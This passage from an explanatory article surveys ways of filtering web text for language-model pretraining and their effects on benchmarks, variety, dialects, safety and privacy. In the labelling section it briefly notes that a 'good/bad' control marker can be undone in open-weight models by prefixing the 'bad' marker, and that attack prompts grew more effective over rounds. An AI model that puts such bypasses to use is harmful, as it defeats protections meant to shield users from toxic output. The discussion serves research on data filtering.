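| 350 million parameters, 100 billion tokens (3.6 passes) | 34.4% | 39.2% | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 350 million parameters, 200 billion tokens (7.2 passes) | not given | 40.2% | 11.2% | 19.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (3.6 passes) | not given | 5.1 points higher | 18.0% | 24.0% |

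Models trained on the filtered text were more accurate in every comparison, and their lead grew slightly with model size. Repetition alone was not enough to improve accuracy, since a model trained on another team's German selection, repeated 4.8 times, scored 33.1%, lower than one trained on random text.

These results are consistent with those of Mohri and colleagues when model size, training length and the amount of available text are considered together. The German collection holds roughly 385 billion tokens, estimated from the average length of the random documents, so the largest run on random text used about half of it, without repetition. In Mohri and colleagues' English experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model had to train on 100 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of 10 billion, before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model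 of the same size on the same number of tokens, but had nearly 40 times as much text to choose from. Both sets of experiments suggest that a filter should help under those conditions.

The studies also differ in what they compared and how they measured it. FineWeb2 had already gone through deduplication and basic cleaning, so the German experiment compared strict filtering with light filtering rather than no filtering. The German benchmarks include a lot of school science, which an educational filter favours. The English study relied mainly on loss, although its noisier results on three benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern.

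Earlier experiments by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, help connect the two. In their tests with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes through DCLM's filtered corpus beat one pass through a RefinedWeb corpus ten times its size, but only because they raised the weight decay. With ten passes, the largest model had a CORE score of 48.9 at the usual weight decay and 52.3 at double that setting, compared with 55.0 for a single pass through enough fresh DCLM text. When there were too few unique tokens for the size of the model, the repeated DCLM text did worse than RefinedWeb.

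Fang and colleagues expect that if text becomes much scarcer than computation, a few passes through the more loosely filtered corpus will give better results, and that developers will loosen their filters as budgets grow. If the same pattern holds in languages with less text online than English, looser filtering should become the better choice at a smaller budget in those languages.

### What this means for safety, privacy and variety

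The performance case for strict quality filters is strongest for small models and small budgets, and it weakens as both grow. Large developers therefore have a reason to keep more forum posts, stories and dialect, even if they care only about loss on educational text. This evidence doesn't show that keeping such text would make their models' writing more varied, because Mohri and colleagues did not measure variety or test their models on fiction or AAL.

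They did not study safety or privacy either. A large model may learn from abusive pages without getting worse at predicting clean ones, but it can still write abuse when prompted to. Safety filters can still be useful for large models, since Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text held back large models more than small ones.

A strict quality filter could harm privacy if it leads developers to repeat the text that remains. In four passes through a corpus, a model is trained on every remaining phone number four times, which makes memorization more likely. A looser filter would let in more people's details, but each would be repeated fewer times. The studies of repetition described here measured loss and benchmark scores, so we can't tell from them which choice exposes more people.

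## Can filters be built to lose less?

Loosening a filter brings back stories and dialect, but also spam, and it tends to help only when a developer has plenty of computation and little text. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep more kinds of text while still selecting strictly. They mostly judge these methods by the same benchmarks that favor strict filters. The table shows what they measured.

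| Method | Coverage of the corpus | Competence | Output variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre quotas | Developer sets the shares | Multiple-choice tests | Not measured |
| Several classifiers together | Amount of text and overlap of websites | Multiple-choice tests | Not measured |
| Selection for variety | Automated variety scores | Multiple-choice tests, code | Not measured |
| Rewriting | Variety of the rewritten text | Multiple-choice tests | Not measured |
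| Labelling | Keeps everything | Language-understanding tests | Measured in very small models |
| Separate cut-offs | Tried for languages, not dialects | Tests in each language | Not measured |

### Fixing each genre's share first

If developers apply a single threshold to the whole web, a short story has to outscore textbook chapters to enter the corpus. They can instead set a token quota for each genre and fill it with the highest-scoring pages in that genre. The threshold then varies by genre, and stories are ranked only against other stories.

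Wettig and colleagues tested this with their 24 topics and 24 formats. They set the shares of topics and formats separately, then multiplied them. For example, if 10% of the corpus should be about health and 20% should be tutorials, then 2% should be health tutorials. Adding these quotas raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and from 55.1% to 56.1% with the DCLM filter. More than a third of the FineWeb-Edu gain came from HellaSwag, which rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, while MMLU hardly changed.

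But these quotas did not protect fiction. Wettig and colleagues had chosen the shares to suit HellaSwag and MMLU, and creative writing got only 0.3%. That is about 90 million tokens in a selection of 30 billion, compared with the 390 million that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps without quotas. Restoring creative writing to its original share of 1.9% would give 570 million, but they did not test how much that would lower accuracy. They also warn that the shares may not suit larger models, because they based them on a few small ones.

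Later work on quotas has similar aims. *Olmix* (2026) compares ways of choosing each topic's share of the training data by testing how well the resulting models predict the right answers to 52 sets of mathematics, coding and common-sense problems. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of web text within each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adapts their method of repeating better text more often. Filtering within topics prevents a whole topic from disappearing because its pages score badly, but it doesn't protect dialects, because a dialect is neither a topic nor a format.

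Quotas also control only how much of each genre is kept. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would still fill a fiction quota with the stories most like teaching material. Most of the rise in perplexity that Wettig and colleagues found came from this kind of selection within categories.

### Combining several classifiers

Different quality classifiers select very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers on a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10%. FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35%, and DCLM's alone chose 54%. Only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 suppliers of pages to both selections. DCLM's top twenty included a fan fiction site, while FineWeb-Edu's included NASA and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

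Su and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, therefore combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own that rate educational value. Each classifier ranks all documents and divides them into twenty equal groups, and a document keeps the highest of its three ranks. If the classifiers agreed completely, the top group would contain 5% of documents. If their choices were unrelated, it would contain

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

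In the actual corpus, the top group had 12.6% of the tokens. The comparison is rough because it mixes tokens and documents, but it suggests that the classifiers disagreed a lot.

The team trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using text that different classifiers had rated as high quality.

| Classifier | Share of text rated high quality | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
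| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0% |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4% |
| Three combined | 25% | 59.4% |

The combination kept more than twice as much text as either classifier alone, without lowering accuracy. A strict classifier therefore seems to reject a lot of text that is as useful for benchmarks as the text it keeps.

Su and colleagues also stopped applying handwritten rules and a perplexity filter to high-scoring pages. The rules and filter had removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Exempting those pages raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% and left the average score on the other tests almost unchanged. The finished corpus has 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text, about four times as much unique text as DCLM. Models trained on the two corpora had similar accuracy.

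A combination of classifiers can recover only text that at least one of them scores highly. Two of these three score educational value, and the third was trained on answers and explanations, so a chat log or a post in AAL could easily score badly on all of them. Developers could add a classifier trained on good fiction or conversation, though it would also let in some bad text by mistake. Su and colleagues tried only one combination and did not measure which genres or dialects it kept.

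### Selecting for variety directly

A quality classifier scores each page separately, so it may accept thousands of near-identical articles on the same subject. Some newer methods instead score a page by how much it differs from the pages already selected.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, convert each document into a vector of length 1. They find the main directions in which the selected vectors point and calculate the share sᵢ of the selection that lies along each direction, so that the shares add up to 1. A new document has a component zᵢ along each direction, and its leverage score is

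ℓ = Σ zᵢ² / (sᵢ + λ)

where λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are only two directions, one for encyclopedic text and one for conversation, and the selection so far is 90% encyclopedic. Ignoring λ, another purely encyclopedic page scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a purely conversational one scores 1/0.1, or 10. A page divided equally between them scores 5.6.

The method goes through the corpus in batches of 1,024 documents. In each batch, it starts with a few random documents, adds those with the highest scores, recalculates the shares and repeats until it has selected 40% or 50% of the batch. Ma and colleagues measured the variety of the selected documents with the Vendi score, which applies the formula for the effective number of categories to shares like these. The score was 204, compared with 168 for random pages. A higher score was likely, since the method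 favours documents that spread the selection over more directions.

They then trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text. The table compares random pages with the 40% of pages that each method selected. A lower loss is better.

| Selection | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Loss on code (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 |
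| DCLM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |

Selecting for variety improved both results compared with random pages, but the DCLM classifier did better on the benchmarks, which test everyday reasoning and school science. Ma and colleagues conclude that the classifier neglects web pages about code. A smaller gap remained when code made up 30% of the training text. Their phrase "systematic exclusion" overstates the evidence, because the DCLM model still predicted code better than the model trained on random pages. Still, the results show that a quality filter can leave a model weaker in a subject that the usual averages don't cover.

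A high leverage score means a page is unusual, so broken pages and strange spam can also score highly. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by cleaning and deduplicating the pages first. Combining variety with a quality score is another way to deal with it.

*Spokes* does this by comparing documents' gradients, since two documents with similar gradients teach the model much the same thing. The method takes gradients from the last two layers of a small model and compresses each to 1,024 numbers. It gives every document a weight and adjusts the weights to maximise

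α × ln(average quality) + (1 − α) × ln(effective number of different gradients)

It then keeps the documents with the highest weights. These weights depend only on variety when α = 0 and only on quality, measured by the FineWeb-Edu score, when α = 1. The table shows average accuracy over ten benchmarks.

| Selection | From DCLM | From FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Quality only | 53.0% | 44.6% |
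| Variety only | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Quality and variety | 54.0% | 46.5% |

Selecting for both worked best on each corpus, even though its pages from DCLM had a lower average quality score than those chosen for quality alone (2.95 compared with 3.18). The advantage on FineWeb depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the quality-only model scored 49.5%, close to guessing. Without BoolQ, the lead over quality filtering falls from 1.9 points to 0.6, which is small enough to be due to chance.

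The quality score itself can also be less tied to a reference set. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, score a document with two models of different sizes that were trained on the same text:

quality = perplexity under the small model / perplexity under the large model

A repetitive page that both models predict easily might have perplexities of 3.0 and 2.9 and score 1.03, while a complex article with perplexities of 40 and 20 would score 2. Keeping the top 70% of documents gave an average accuracy of 51.3%, compared with 50.7% for a classifier with a reference set and 48.2% for random text. By the researchers' measure, the selected text was also more varied in meaning than the unfiltered corpus.

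However, the two models were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on pages linked from Reddit. When the researchers used models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly lower than with the classifier. Some of the method's success may therefore still depend on someone choosing good text to train the two models.

### Rewriting pages instead of removing them

To salvage low-scoring pages, Su and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model paraphrase them in high-quality English like that of Wikipedia. This reduced the text from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. Training on the rewritten pages instead of the originals raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0%, but MMLU fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced some false information, but they did not check the facts in the new versions. They also say that the risk of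 losing variety needs further study.

Rewriting a page this way keeps its subject but deliberately changes its style. A forum post about repairing a tractor may keep its advice but lose its jokes, dialect and arguments with other users. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares this kind of rewriting to aggressive filtering. Su and colleagues deleted rewritten passages of fewer than 50 tokens, so very short texts may disappear.

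Measurements confirm that rewritten text is less varied. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted the distinct word pairs in equal numbers of documents and found fewer in several kinds of machine-written text than in good web pages. The web pages still had the most after the researchers adjusted for length, although text from their own rewriting method came close. When they plotted documents by meaning, most Wikipedia-style rewrites formed a separate cluster.

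*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead measured how predictable the text was to a language model. Ordinary web pages ranged from very easy to very hard to predict. Standard rewriting produced mostly easy text and lost much of the hard end, where unusual writing is likely to be. A rewriting model trained to preserve the original range came much closer to that range but did not match it.

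Using a more capable rewriting model may not solve the problem. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a model's general ability did not predict how useful its rewrites were for training. It also reports diminishing returns from standard machine-written text because the style varies too little. A model trained on such text could become less varied too. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on another model's output inherited and amplified its lack of variety. Rewriting is therefore a reasonable way to save facts from messy pages but a poor way to save fiction or dialect.

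### Labelling text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep unwanted text and teach the model to recognise it as unwanted. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence in their training text with a toxicity classifier, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and trained the model on all the sentences. When generating text, they started the model with the "good" marker and blocked the "bad" one. They did the same for personal information and for badly formatted computer code.

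The experiments compared labelling with ordinary training and with filtering, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The filter dropped the worst documents and repeated the rest to reach the same number of tokens. Labelling reduced the average toxicity score of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but in the experiments on personal information and code it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model. After further training on language-understanding tests, the models from the toxicity experiment scored similarly: 72.1 with ordinary training, 71.4 with labelling and 71.0 with filtering.

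Korbak and colleagues also measured the variety of the models' writing by calculating the entropy of the words in 2,048 samples from each model. In the toxicity and personal information experiments, labelling lowered the entropy and filtering lowered it to some extent, though neither caused a collapse. This is one of the few matched tests of how filtering affects output variety, and it gives some support to the idea that filtering narrows a model's writing.

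The test is limited because the models were tiny and the filters targeted toxicity and personal information rather than quality. Word entropy can fall just because a model uses fewer insults and names, and it doesn't measure whether the model's stories have similar plots. The filtered model also trained on repeated text, which may have had its own effect.

Labelling preserves coverage completely, but the model will still avoid whatever the classifier labels as bad. If a toxicity classifier mistakes AAL for abuse, a model trained with those labels may learn to understand AAL but rarely write it. Like the steering in Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, labelling is also easy to undo in an open-weight model, because anyone can put the "bad" marker at the start of a prompt. Even with the "good" marker, prompts designed to provoke toxic text became more successful over ten rounds of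 attack.

Newer versions of the idea need fewer judgements about what is good. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trains a model with each page's web address in front of the text. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address then made the model's writing less toxic, and the effect was larger than in a model trained without addresses. In principle, a user could ask for the style of a fan fiction site in the same way, so style could be chosen with each request instead of being fixed before training. However, the published test measured toxicity, not how well the model could switch between styles.

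### A separate cut-off for each dialect

If a toxicity classifier gives harmless text in a dialect higher scores than other harmless text, developers could set a higher cut-off for removing text in that dialect. The invented example below has a million documents, 10,000 of them in the dialect, and 2% of each group are harmful. With one cut-off, the filter wrongly removes 10% of harmless dialect documents and 2% of other harmless documents. The second column shows the result of raising the dialect's cut-off until its false positive rate is also 2%.

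| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable dialect documents removed | 980 of 9,800 | 196 of 9,800 |
| Harmful dialect documents admitted | 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Other harmful documents admitted | 3,960 of 19,800 | 3,960 of 19,800 |
| All harmful documents admitted | 3,980 | 4,020 |

The change saves 784 acceptable documents and admits 40 more harmful ones, which raises the number of harmful documents left in the whole collection by 1%. All 40 are in the dialect, so the harmful share of the remaining dialect documents rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the model would train on abusive uses of the dialect more often. The filter now has equal false positive rates, but it catches 70% of harmful documents in the dialect and 80% of the others. Developers could instead equalise the rates by filtering all other documents more strictly, but raising their false positive rate to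 10% would remove nearly 78,000 more acceptable documents.

Identifying which documents are in the dialect is harder. Readers found features of AAL in fewer than half of the C4 texts that a detector had labelled as AAL. With a detector that poor, much of the leniency would go to lists of search terms and spam that imitates slang. Developers would also need people to judge which dialect texts are acceptable, and the AAL speakers in that study often disagreed.

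The closest large-scale experiment filtered each language separately, but not each dialect. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a quality classifier for each language on examples in that language, such as exam questions and conversations with assistants, and kept only the highest-scoring documents, for example the top 10%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text needed as little as 15% as much training to match the MMLU score of one trained on unselected text.

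Keeping a fixed share of each language is easier than equalising false positive rates, because nobody has to label acceptable documents. However, the filter will keep more spam in languages that have more of it. The same approach might work for AAL, but software can usually distinguish French from German much more reliably than one variety of English from another. Developers would also need a set of good examples in AAL, ideally chosen with its speakers.

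### Publishing what each filter removes

Developers can't tell whether any of these changes helped a particular group unless they audit the filter by running it on text from known groups and measuring how much of each group's text it removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this for mentions of men and women, and Lucy and colleagues did it for website owners' occupations and locations. Both teams had to reconstruct or borrow the filters, but a developer could audit its own before training.

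A useful audit would report each group's removal rate, its share of the corpus and how much of its text remains after every step. All three matter because they can lead to different conclusions, as they did for mentions of women.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough text from small groups. To estimate a removal rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

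documents from the group. For a rate near 10% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 864 documents. If the group wrote one document in a thousand, a random sample would need about 864,000 documents to include that many. Scoring them would be cheap compared with training a large model, but identifying the group's documents would be slow without a reliable detector. Known sources, such as transcripts of AAL speakers, make this easier, though they may not represent what those speakers write online.

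A removal rate also doesn't show whether the removals were mistakes, so someone has to read a sample of the removed text. Publishing all the removed text would let outsiders look for losses that the developers hadn't considered. Outsiders can already do this for C4, which is available with and without its blocklist, and Su and colleagues have published their corpus divided into quality levels. For safety and privacy filters, full publication would expose the abuse and phone numbers again, so it makes more sense to publish the removal rates and let vetted auditors read the samples.
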